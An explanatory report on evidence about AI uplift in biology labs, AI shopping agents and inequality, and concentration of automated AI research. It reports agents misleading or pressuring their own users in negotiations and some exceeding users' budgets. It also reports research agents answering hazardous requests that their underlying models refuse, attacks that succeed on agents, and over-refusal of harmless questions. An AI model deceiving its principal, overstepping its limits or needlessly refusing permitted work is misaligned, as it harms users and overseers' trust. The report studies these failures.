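Here N is the number of people who want to do dangerous research, i is the share of them who can get the information, s is the share of those who also have the skill, and m is the share of people with both who can also get the materials. With 1,000 such people and shares of 10%, 5% and 20%, one person could do it. If AI raised i from 10% to 50% and nothing else changed, five could.

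But s would probably fall as i rose, because people who could already find and understand the information are likely to have more training than those who need AI for it. The true increase would then be smaller than fivefold. If AI also taught practical skills, s might not fall at all. The dispute is therefore largely about whether a model can help someone with hands-on laboratory work.

An attacker would also face some of the costs and delays of physical testing that limit how much AI speeds up ordinary science.

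### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet, with AI features blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that normally screen out dangerous requests.

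The tasks modelled how a scientist produces a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. Participants received goals, an equipped laboratory and a list of supplies, but no instructions. They had to work out the method, choose the materials and do everything by hand, without asking another person for help.

Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. The groups didn't differ significantly on any individual task either, although the AI group did better on four of the five. The strongest hint of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group also did so about six days sooner on average.

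Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval: 0.74 to 2.62). A value of 1 would mean no effect, so the interval includes both no effect and a considerable one. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

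The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps and recorded how far everyone got. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group got that far. So AI seems to have helped people start and keep going, even if it didn't help them finish within eight weeks. With more time, some of them might have finished, or they might have got stuck at the same difficult step as everyone else.

Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group found the models less helpful by the end than in the second week. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

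### Why nine completions settle so little

If two more people in the AI group had finished, its success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the internet group's 6.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI lowering the completion rate from 6.6% to under 2% or raising it to about 17%.

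Before the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the sequence. The tasks turned out to be much harder, and so few participants completed the sequence that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%.

The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group shows how large a trial would have to be:

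n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI, and the first two numbers stand for a one-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of detecting the effect. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 250 people per group, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Easier tasks or a longer trial would also help, because more people would succeed.

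The trial is evidence against the most alarming claims about models of that time. If mid-2025 models had made novices ten times as likely to succeed, about 50 of the 77 people would have finished. But the trial can't support the claim that AI gives no help, and its authors warn against using it to estimate the most harm the best models could do.

The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the researchers provided the laboratory and materials and participants never had to combine the tasks into a complete project. But participants could not study between sessions or get help from a friend with laboratory experience, which made the trial harder.

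### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Many people read the result as evidence for tacit knowledge, since the novices failed even though the models held a great deal of knowledge. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer a different explanation. Their team, from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reviewed participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked closely at one task, which began with a choice of materials and method that required no hands-on skill.

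In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials requested the right ones. But many asked for several options and then used the wrong one. Only 29 ended up with a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56) based on the original figures.

The models had often given wrong advice about this choice. This matters for forecasting because developers can correct a model's advice more easily than a user's lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

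The 41% figure may be too high, though. Participants who made the right choice despite poor advice were probably more capable than the rest, who might have done worse in the lab even with the correct materials. SecureBio had also already argued that people exaggerate the tacit-knowledge barrier, so the finding fits its existing view. Still, the notebooks are good evidence that many participants could not have succeeded, however good their manual skills.

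### Novices at a computer

AI makes a much larger difference to work done on a computer. Zhang and colleagues, a team mainly from Scale AI and SecureBio, gave entirely computer-based problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The problems included programming tasks and virology questions, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI could use several models and compare their answers.

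Novices' accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it. The study describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and their accuracy was roughly three and a half times as high. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't use AI, so this doesn't show that the novices were as useful as experts in a laboratory.

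In the one set of tasks where AI did not help, the researchers gave participants the published paper they needed. The internet group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI helps most when people have to find the right source, and that giving them the source removes the advantage. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, so the explanation needs another test.

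Both studies used models from about the same time, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain why AI helped more on the computer. A more likely reason is that a model can answer a written question by itself, while at the bench it can't handle the equipment and has only the information the user thinks to describe or photograph. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models working alone often did better than the novices they were helping. In Hong and colleagues' trial, which took place at the bench, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image.

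An error in one step of a laboratory procedure affects the steps that follow, whereas a wrong answer on a test affects only the marks for that question. A novice may not know which laboratory step went wrong.

Newer models have improved, but they still make errors in practical planning. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) took 149 changes that scientists had made to published laboratory procedures and asked nine models to make similar changes on paper. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 59.2%, and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. The researchers work for Benchling, which sells software to laboratories. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, notes that many tests use clean images chosen for scientific papers, but real laboratory work involves failed experiments and conflicting observations. High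 scores on older tests may therefore exaggerate how much a model would help someone in the laboratory.

### Research agents and refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests. Two studies from 2026 found that the same models may refuse less when they run inside a research agent.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, asked 31 systems 2,400 hazardous questions from 12 fields, including economics and law as well as the natural sciences. Each response received a score of

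S = H × R × (E + N)/8

where H, from 1 to 5, is how dangerous the question is. R is 0 if the system refused and 1 if it answered. E and N, each from 1 to 4, measure how usable the answer is and how much it adds to what the public can easily find. A refusal scores 0, and the worst possible answer scores 5.

Agents that search the web and write reports averaged 1.504, 32% higher than the 1.137 average for ordinary chat models (higher scores are worse). But the two groups contain different underlying models. For eight of the nine agents, the study also tested the underlying model on its own, which allows a fairer comparison. Seven of these agents scored worse than their own model and one scored better. The eight agents averaged 1.54, compared with 0.95 for the models alone, counting each model once for every agent that used it.

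The usual reason was fewer refusals. o3 refused 82.2% of the hazardous questions as a chat model but only 45.0% as a research agent. The answers it did give as an agent were slightly less harmful than those it gave as a chat model.

The results for one agent, Gemini Deep Research, are inconsistent. It reportedly refused 63.1% of questions and averaged 3.010 on the rest, which would give an overall score of about 1.11 rather than the published 1.856. If the refusal rate is correct, the agents' lead over chat models falls from 32% to 25%, which would not change the general finding.

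*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) compared five science agents with the models they ran on, using 50 harmful chemistry requests. The tests included plain requests and an automated attack that adapts to the model's replies. The table gives the range across the five agents.

| Underlying model | Change in harmful answers to plain requests, in points | Attack success on the model alone | Attack success on the agents |
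| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 to +70 | 56% | 36–76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 to +46 | 2% | 38–60% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −2 to +18 | 10% | 28–66% |
| GPT-6-Luna | −2 to 0 | 2% | 8–30% |

With 50 requests, each one counts for 2 percentage points, so the smallest changes mean little, but the largest are far too big to be chance. GPT-5.2 alone gave harmful answers to 2% of plain requests, while one agent running on it gave them to 72%. The same agent showed no increase with GPT-6-Luna, the newest model in the study. The attack still worked better on agents running GPT-6-Luna than on the model alone, though less well than on agents running GPT-5.5.

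Lee and colleagues don't know which part of an agent causes the change. For example, its instructions might make every request look like routine chemistry, or it might call the model several times and get an answer on a later attempt. They recommend testing the whole agent and retesting it whenever its model, tools or instructions change. This seems right, since a developer who tested only GPT-5.2 would have missed almost all of that agent's harmful answers.

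However, neither study shows that an agent helps anyone cause harm. AI models scored the answers in both studies. Li and colleagues checked the AI scores against experts' on 173 questions and found fairly good agreement, but Lee and colleagues had no chemist check whether the answers were correct. A wrong answer to a harmful request might slow an attacker down, as wrong advice slowed the novices in the laboratory. Neither study tested an agent that controls laboratory equipment. Such an agent could matter more, because it might replace some of the hands-on skill that novices lack.

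### What developers conclude about their own models

AI companies have to decide how to release a model before anyone has run a long trial with it. OpenAI classifies a model as "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it applied this classification as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence the model could provide such help.

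Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in 2025. One reason, according to Zhang and colleagues, was that the model had noticeably helped novices in the company's trials on acquiring biological weapons. Hong and colleagues also gave their participants Opus 4 models, but found no significant gain in laboratory work. Both results can be true, because a person can write a much better plan and still be unable to carry it out.

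Anthropic now uses one threshold, CB-1, for help with known chemical and biological weapons and another, CB-2, for help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, the company said that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

In these self-assessments, each company wrote its own thresholds, chose the tests and decided whether its model had crossed those thresholds. It has a commercial reason to set them high, though it may also want to look responsible or make its model sound powerful. Outsiders can't easily check the decision, partly because publishing the full tests could help an attacker.

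Anthropic's statement about well-resourced groups also points to a gap in the trials, which have mostly studied novices. AI might help trained biologists more, because they can ask better questions and notice when an answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason AI has helped scientists in other studies but did little for their own participants. If so, the greatest danger may come from a small group with some existing skill, and a trial of beginners would not detect it.

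### What safeguards cost honest researchers

The simplest safeguard is for the model to refuse, but refusals also block people who study dangerous things in order to prevent them. Li and colleagues measured this with 600 harmless questions, on topics such as detection and emergency response, that used the same alarming words as their hazardous questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 74.8% of the harmless questions and 54.5% of the hazardous ones, so it may have been reacting to the vocabulary more than to the purpose. GPT-5.4 refused 26.0% of the harmless questions.

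The researchers designed these questions to trigger mistakes, so a typical biologist would get fewer refusals, though a virologist or toxicologist might get many. Five of the nine research agents refused none of the harmless questions, but they all answered more of the hazardous ones than the same models did alone.

Refusals may not stop many determined users. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. The researchers inferred this from what people wrote, so some may have had trouble they didn't mention. The tasks also came from tests of biological skill, and a model might reasonably answer some of them for anyone.

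Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible but false answer may deter attackers better than a refusal, because attackers who are refused know to try something else. The laboratory trial gives this some support, because wrong advice held novices back. But a model can't reliably tell an attacker from a student, and false advice could injure an honest user or ruin their experiment. Researchers would also have good reason to stop trusting the model's other answers.

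Vetted access avoids some of these problems. The developer checks who a researcher is and where they work, then lets them use a model with fewer restrictions. A university virologist with an institutional email address could probably qualify easily. A student, a small company or a scientist in a country the developer knows little about might not, which can add to existing inequalities in research. Someone with a good reason for access could also misuse the model, or someone else could steal their account.

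None of these measures works well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Safeguards on materials don't depend on the model. For example, companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is, whether the customer learned what to order from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague. Some legitimate orders from vaccine researchers resemble dangerous ones and have to wait for a person to review them. Screening also fails if an attacker can buy from a company that doesn't do it. Hong and colleagues' trial didn't test how much of a barrier screening is, because the participants never had to buy anything.

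## Who gains when assistants buy and bargain for people?

In the few experiments on this question, people with stronger models got better deals, usually by a modest amount, and people with weaker models showed little sign of noticing. Assistants could still reduce inequality, because even a weak one may bargain better than a person without help. But an assistant may favour sellers who pay its maker, and its user would find that just as hard to notice.

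### A market run by Claude

The most realistic experiment is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let Claude trade their belongings for them. Each got $100 to spend and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then posted listings and haggled in the office's Slack, and nobody could step in until the trading was over.

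Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only one version was real, an all-Opus market in which agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants didn't learn which version was real until they had answered a survey about all four. One person ended up with the same snowboard he already owned, but most participants said they would take part again.

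People never carried out the deals in the mixed markets, so nobody lost money to a stronger model. Anthropic compared prices using all 782 deals from the four versions. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so each gap was 12% or 13%. In one case, the same two people's agents agreed on $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Opus agents also made about two more deals per person than Haiku agents.

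The measured gaps may be slightly too large, because agents chose whom to trade with and Opus may have found better opportunities. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers did get higher prices, but mostly because they set higher asking prices.

### Would people notice a worse deal?

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

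The fairness scores support this, though complaints in opposite directions could cancel out in an average. The rankings are weaker evidence. With only 28 people, a 17–11 split means that anywhere from about 40% to 80% of such people could prefer the Opus results, so many of them may have noticed a difference.

Real users would probably find it harder to tell when a weaker model has got them a worse deal. Participants saw the results of all four markets, but someone who sends an assistant to buy a used bike sees only one price. There is no official price to compare it with, and the user can't know what a better model would have paid.

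The participants were volunteers from one AI company trading with colleagues, and one asked his agent not to come across as a haggler. A car dealer's agent would probably push harder. Anthropic also charges more for its stronger models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they get better deals. Both models now have successors, and the gap between the successors could be larger or smaller.

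### Cars, houses and broken budgets

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated larger purchases in *The Automated but Risky Game* by having nine models bargain over real electronics, vehicles and properties. They gave the seller's agent an estimated wholesale cost and the buyer's agent a budget that it was not supposed to exceed.

The researchers compared DeepSeek-R1, the strong model, with three weaker ones in 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. Against a strong seller, weak buyers paid about 1% to 2% more than a strong buyer did, and against a strong buyer, weak sellers received 7% to 14% less than a strong seller did. These percentages are based on average payments of more than $1 million, so they mostly reflect the property sales and may not apply to cheaper goods such as laptops.

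Some buying agents also exceeded their users' budgets. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, did so in 11.76% of cases, and GPT-3.5 in 6.25%. Even o3, the strongest negotiator overall, did so in 2.73% of cases. All these models are now old, and a spending cap in the scaffolding would prevent such errors.

A cap would not stop an agent from overpaying when its budget is generous. Buyers' agents got smaller discounts when they had more to spend, and the average discount varied by nearly 9 percentage points across budget levels. Some agents revealed a high budget when the seller asked, then agreed to pay more than the retail price. A rich user could therefore pay more than a poorer user with the same careless assistant.

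### Advice or delegation

In Project Deal, the agents acted alone. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do better by keeping control. In groups of three, 243 people played three games in which they traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. In one game an AI adviser recommended each move, in another an AI coach commented on the player's own plan, and in the third players could let an AI delegate move for them. All three assistants used the same model, and players could ignore their help.

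When asked which assistant they would want in future, 44% of participants chose the adviser and only 19% chose the delegate. But only the delegate seemed to help. Groups without AI achieved 54% of the greatest possible gain from trade, and access to the delegate raised this by about 8 percentage points. The adviser and coach made almost no difference.

The paper's summary describes the delegate's effect as significant, but it was significant only before correcting for the three comparisons the researchers made. The p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if the delegate had no effect) was 0.033 before the correction and 0.10 after it. The groups without AI also came from an earlier study. Each player had only 60 seconds to propose a trade, and the model used about 10 of them, which left less time to read advice or revise a plan. An adviser might help users more when they have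 longer to decide.

The researchers think people weakened the AI's proposals by changing or rejecting them, often in favour of familiar one-for-one swaps. When delegates were available, even trades that players proposed by hand created more value. So delegation can help the other side too, if it finds trades that both sides want. In Project Deal's price gaps, by contrast, every dollar a buyer saves is a dollar less for the seller.

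User involvement did help in a later study of haggling. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations in which an agent could sometimes consult its user, played by another model. Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average. The gain was largest in two of the seven games, which involved agreeing on the price of a single item and splitting $100. The overall gain disappeared when the user only made remarks such as "I'll leave it to you".

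However, in 14.3% of the games the agent misled or pressured its own user. One told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48, and another invented a two-minute deadline. So users who approve every deal may be relying on a false account of it. A simple protection would be to have the scaffolding show the user the other side's actual offer instead of the agent's summary.

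### What a weaker assistant might cost a household

If a household's assistant makes b negotiated purchases and s sales a year, Project Deal's price gaps imply a yearly loss of

$2.45 × b + $2.68 × s

For a household that makes 50 purchases and 10 sales, the difference between using Haiku and using Opus is about $149. This doesn't show whether the household would have done better without an assistant. It also covers only prices that an assistant can negotiate, which excludes most groceries.

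The loss could be much larger if it grows with the price, as it may for a car or a kitchen. The table applies two percentages to purchases, 2% from the property-heavy simulation and 12% from Project Deal.

| Negotiable spending per year | Loss at 2% | Loss at 12% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $20 | $120 |
| $5,000 | $100 | $600 |
| $20,000 | $400 | $2,400 |

The 12% comes from items that cost about $20 on average, so it is probably too high for the bottom row.

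Suppose the stronger assistant costs $20 a month more, or $240 a year. In either case, the household that spends $1,000 would lose money by upgrading, while the household that spends $20,000 would save more than the upgrade costs. So a subscription offered to everyone at the same price is a better deal for people who spend more.

### Availability, quality and quantity

In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) divide such differences into three kinds: whether people can get and use an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. They collected no new data for this framework, but the experiments above can test parts of it.

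Google announced its free assistant functions for only six countries. People who have an agent may also not use it. In *Choose Your Agent*, 28% to 38% of players, depending on the kind of help, never used AI for a proposal, although it was free and one click away. Some had good reasons, such as preferring to decide for themselves, but free access alone would not give everyone the same benefit.

The evidence is strongest for quality, since better models got better prices in both Project Deal and the simulated negotiations. Quality also includes speed, reliability and access to other services. An excellent model is not much use for shopping if the largest shops block it.

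None of these experiments gave some users more agents than others, so they say nothing directly about quantity. For comparing prices, the advantage of many agents should fade quickly. If quotes for a repair are spread evenly between $80 and $120, the lowest of n quotes will on average be

$80 + $40/(n + 1)

That is $100 with one quote, $90 with three, $84 with nine and $81 with 39. A single assistant could easily collect nine quotes, so a richer neighbour with many agents would save only a few dollars more. The number of agents could matter much more for things in short supply. If 1,000 agents try to book the same ten restaurant tables, someone who runs 100 of them has a large advantage over someone who runs one.

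### Could cheap assistants narrow the gap?

Companies already have lawyers, professional negotiators and pricing software, and wealthy people can hire brokers and personal assistants. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that agents could give ordinary people similar help. An agent could compare prices, challenge an unfair charge or cancel a forgotten subscription.

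Suppose a wealthy buyer's broker gets 10% off a car and an ordinary buyer gets nothing. If a cheap assistant gets the ordinary buyer 6% off, the gap falls from 10 percentage points to 4, even though a premium assistant might have got 8%. Project Deal couldn't have shown this kind of benefit, because everyone in it had an agent. Sharp and colleagues note that in several studies of AI at work, less experienced staff gained the most, although they were using AI as a tool rather than handing it the whole job.

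Firms will get better agents too, and they may gain more from them than customers gain from theirs. In the simulated negotiations, changing the seller's model against a GPT-3.5 buyer moved the average discount by 14.9 percentage points, while changing the buyer's model against a GPT-3.5 seller moved it by only 2.6. This difference may not hold in real shops.

Assistants may help consumers more where no one haggles. A person can often save money just by buying the same kettle from a cheaper shop, and a modest model can find that shop. It can also wait on hold for an hour to dispute a $15 fee that a busy person would let go. These savings don't require outwitting anyone, so the quality of the model should matter less. I expect cheap assistants to narrow the gap here first, provided they can reach the shops and they search on the user's behalf.

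### Whom does the assistant serve?

An assistant can influence a purchase without persuading its user, because it chooses what the user sees. If someone says "order more coffee", the assistant needs a default shop, and its maker could charge a shop to be the default. If someone asks for a good kettle, the assistant ranks hundreds of kettles and shows three. Sellers could pay for a higher rank, as they already do in many search results.

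Suppose the assistant ranks each product by

score = v + λc

where v is what the product is worth to the user after paying for it, c is the commission the seller pays, and λ is how much weight the assistant gives to that commission. A loyal assistant has λ = 0. Say one kettle is worth $30 to the user and pays no commission, while another is worth $28 and pays $5. With λ = 0.5, the second kettle wins by 30.5 to 30. The user loses $2 and still gets a decent kettle, so they have little reason to complain. Across 10 million such purchases, users would lose $20 million.

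Sellers can also influence an assistant without paying its maker. Allouah and colleagues tested this in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) by sending agents to a mock online shop and randomly changing the products' positions, prices and labels. The agents tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored and to favour those the shop had endorsed. They also favoured certain positions on the page, which differed between models. Small changes to a product's description could raise its sales considerably.

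Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which AI agents acted for customers and businesses. The customers' agents favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. Human shoppers can be impatient too, but an agent could easily wait for five offers. Developers can probably fix this habit, but sellers will look for others to exploit.

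### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

A shop may not want its customers to use outside assistants. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon complained that the assistant didn't identify itself and broke the site's terms. It also argued that it has to filter out ad views by AI before charging advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to block agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

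Both arguments could be true. An advertiser shouldn't have to pay when a program loads a page, and Amazon also loses money if its customers stop looking at advertisements.

The case first concerned American laws against computer hacking. On 9 March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. An appeals court suspended the ban about a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026). It overturned the ban on 4 August. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*, the court found that the customer, with the assistant's help, was the one accessing Amazon's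 computers. The institute had urged the court to reject Amazon's reading of the law.

In September the appeals court turned down another request from Amazon, leaving its August decision in place. In that decision, the court warned that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling did not require Amazon to allow agents. On 20 September Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse, and the next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin (2026) writes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that both moves relied on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon said that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said that the agent can't see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also objected that agents bypass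 its personalised recommendations, though a customer may use an agent for that reason.

On 1 December a federal judge dismissed part of Amazon's amended complaint against Perplexity but let Amazon pursue claims about the assistant's use on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has yet made a final decision on whether a shop may exclude an agent that its customer has chosen.

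### Assistants loyal to their users

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar argued in a 2025 paper, *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, that people need agents they control. They warned that if the companies that dominate search and shopping also run the agents, those companies could use them to collect more data and keep out competitors. They called for common technical standards, rules to stop platforms from shutting out rivals' agents, and public access to computing power and to capable models that the platforms don't own.

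Pattison and colleagues, including Kolt and Lazar, propose three principles. First, people should normally be able to send an agent to use any service they are allowed to use themselves. Second, agents should identify themselves, and platforms should disclose how they treat agents. Third, platforms should restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm, and should use the least restrictive means available.

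Under these principles, Amazon could insist that Muse identify itself. It could then exclude Muse's visits when billing advertisers, which would resolve one of its complaints without a ban. But an agent that identifies itself is also easier to block, so developers have little reason to identify their agents unless platforms accept limits on blocking. Amazon could still refuse an agent that stored passwords insecurely.

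An assistant that is independent of the shop may still act against its user's interests. In late November, two users of Perplexity's Comet browser sued the company, alleging that the browser recorded which websites they visited even after they had turned tracking off, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*. They have not proved this in court, and Perplexity did not immediately comment.

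An assistant's loyalty also depends on who pays for it. A company funded by subscriptions has less reason to steer purchases, but poorer users may choose a free assistant funded by sellers. That assistant could be both less loyal and worse at negotiating. A public or subsidised assistant might avoid this, but it would need continued funding as models improve.

An outside auditor could check whether commissions steer an assistant's choices by giving it the same shopping request many times and randomly changing which seller pays a commission. If the assistant picks sellers more often when they pay, the commission is affecting its choices. The auditor would need the company's cooperation to change real commissions, and would have to repeat the test after updates because a new model may rank the same products differently.

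## Is the ability to do automated research concentrating in few hands?

It is, to some extent. Three companies control most of the world's computing power for AI, and the firms that develop the best models can use them for their own research months before anyone else. But several firms have models of similar quality, and the best open-weight models are only a few months behind. Whether the gap grows depends mostly on how much AI speeds up the development of better AI. The best evidence on that comes from one company, Anthropic, and most of it isn't public.

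### The argument in steps

Research needs skilled people, who take many years to train and work for thousands of separate universities, companies and governments. If agents can do some of their work, an organisation can get more research done by running more agents. The number it can run is

N = C / c

where C is the computing power it can use and c is the amount each agent needs. A firm with 100 times a university's computing power can run 100 times as many copies of the same agent. It probably wouldn't get 100 times as much research, because many copies would try the same ideas or wait for the same experiment. If output grew with the square root of N, the firm would get ten times as much.

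A firm that develops the best models can use each one before releasing it, including to build the next one. If this speeds up the leading firms more than it speeds up everyone else, their lead grows.

| Step | How well established it is |
| --- | --- |
| Agents do work that used to need scarce experts | Observed in programming and some mathematics, but mostly not in open-ended research |
| More computing power allows more agents | Observed, though the gain in research may be much smaller |
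| A few firms have most of the computing power and the best models | Observed, but they are not all the same firms |
| Developers use their best models before others can | Observed |
| Early use speeds up work on the next model | Probable at Anthropic, by an uncertain amount |
| The leaders pull further ahead of everyone else | Inferred |

The argument that the ability to do automated research is concentrating in few hands is strongest for research that needs only computers. An organisation with a million AI agents still needs patients to test a drug, and universities and hospitals have most of the access to patients.

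### Who has the computing power

Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI. Chip supply is even more concentrated. Nvidia held 83% of the market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors.

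Universities have fallen far behind companies in access to large AI computers. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that companies' share of these computers' total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, with governments and universities holding the rest. About 75% of that performance was in the United States and 15% in China, leaving roughly a tenth for all other countries. These shares are uncertain because the data covered only a minority of the world's AI chips.

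Not all the companies that own the computers have the best models. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, and of the three largest owners, only Google has a long record of building leading models. This gives the cloud companies and the model developers some power over each other. It also means a university with enough money can rent the same kind of chips as Anthropic.

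Few universities could afford to train a leading model, though. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, industry produced over 90% of notable models in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, dataset size or training time for several of their largest models, so outsiders can learn less from them.

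Most scientists only need to use a model, not train one, and many haven't started using the agents they could already buy. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March and found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted agents that write and run analysis code. For the other 80%, a lack of time, training or interest may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of computing power.

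### Models that outsiders can't use

In spring 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios reported in September that OpenAI would similarly limit GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The version that OpenAI released more widely refuses advanced hacking requests.

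Blocking one kind of request does little to concentrate research in general, since a chemist can still use Astra for chemistry. Withholding a whole model concentrates it much more. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts came from an unreleased model, so mathematicians elsewhere could read the results but couldn't use the model on their own problems.

Companies have continued to hold back models since October. Reuters reported that OpenAI called off its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In early November Anthropic had three unreleased models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It had finished training the first in July, the second in August or September and the third in September or October.

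So the oldest of the three had been ready for at least three months. Some delay is unavoidable because a company has to test a model before releasing it, and users would be worse off without that testing. But the company's staff can use the model in the meantime, as Anthropic's staff did.

### How much of its research Claude leads

Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The levels range from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, called "leads", it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises.

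In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at a level where Claude collaborated or led, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. If that number held day and night, the agents would work as many hours a year as about 130,000 full-time employees (30,000 × 8,760/2,000). An hour of an agent's time may produce much less than an hour of a good researcher's, or occasionally more, but no university department could run this many agents.

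Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and had its own models rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. If the models overstate Claude's role equally every month, the 26% is too high but the rise is probably real. Part of the rise could be an illusion if staff merely began to write more about Claude in Slack.

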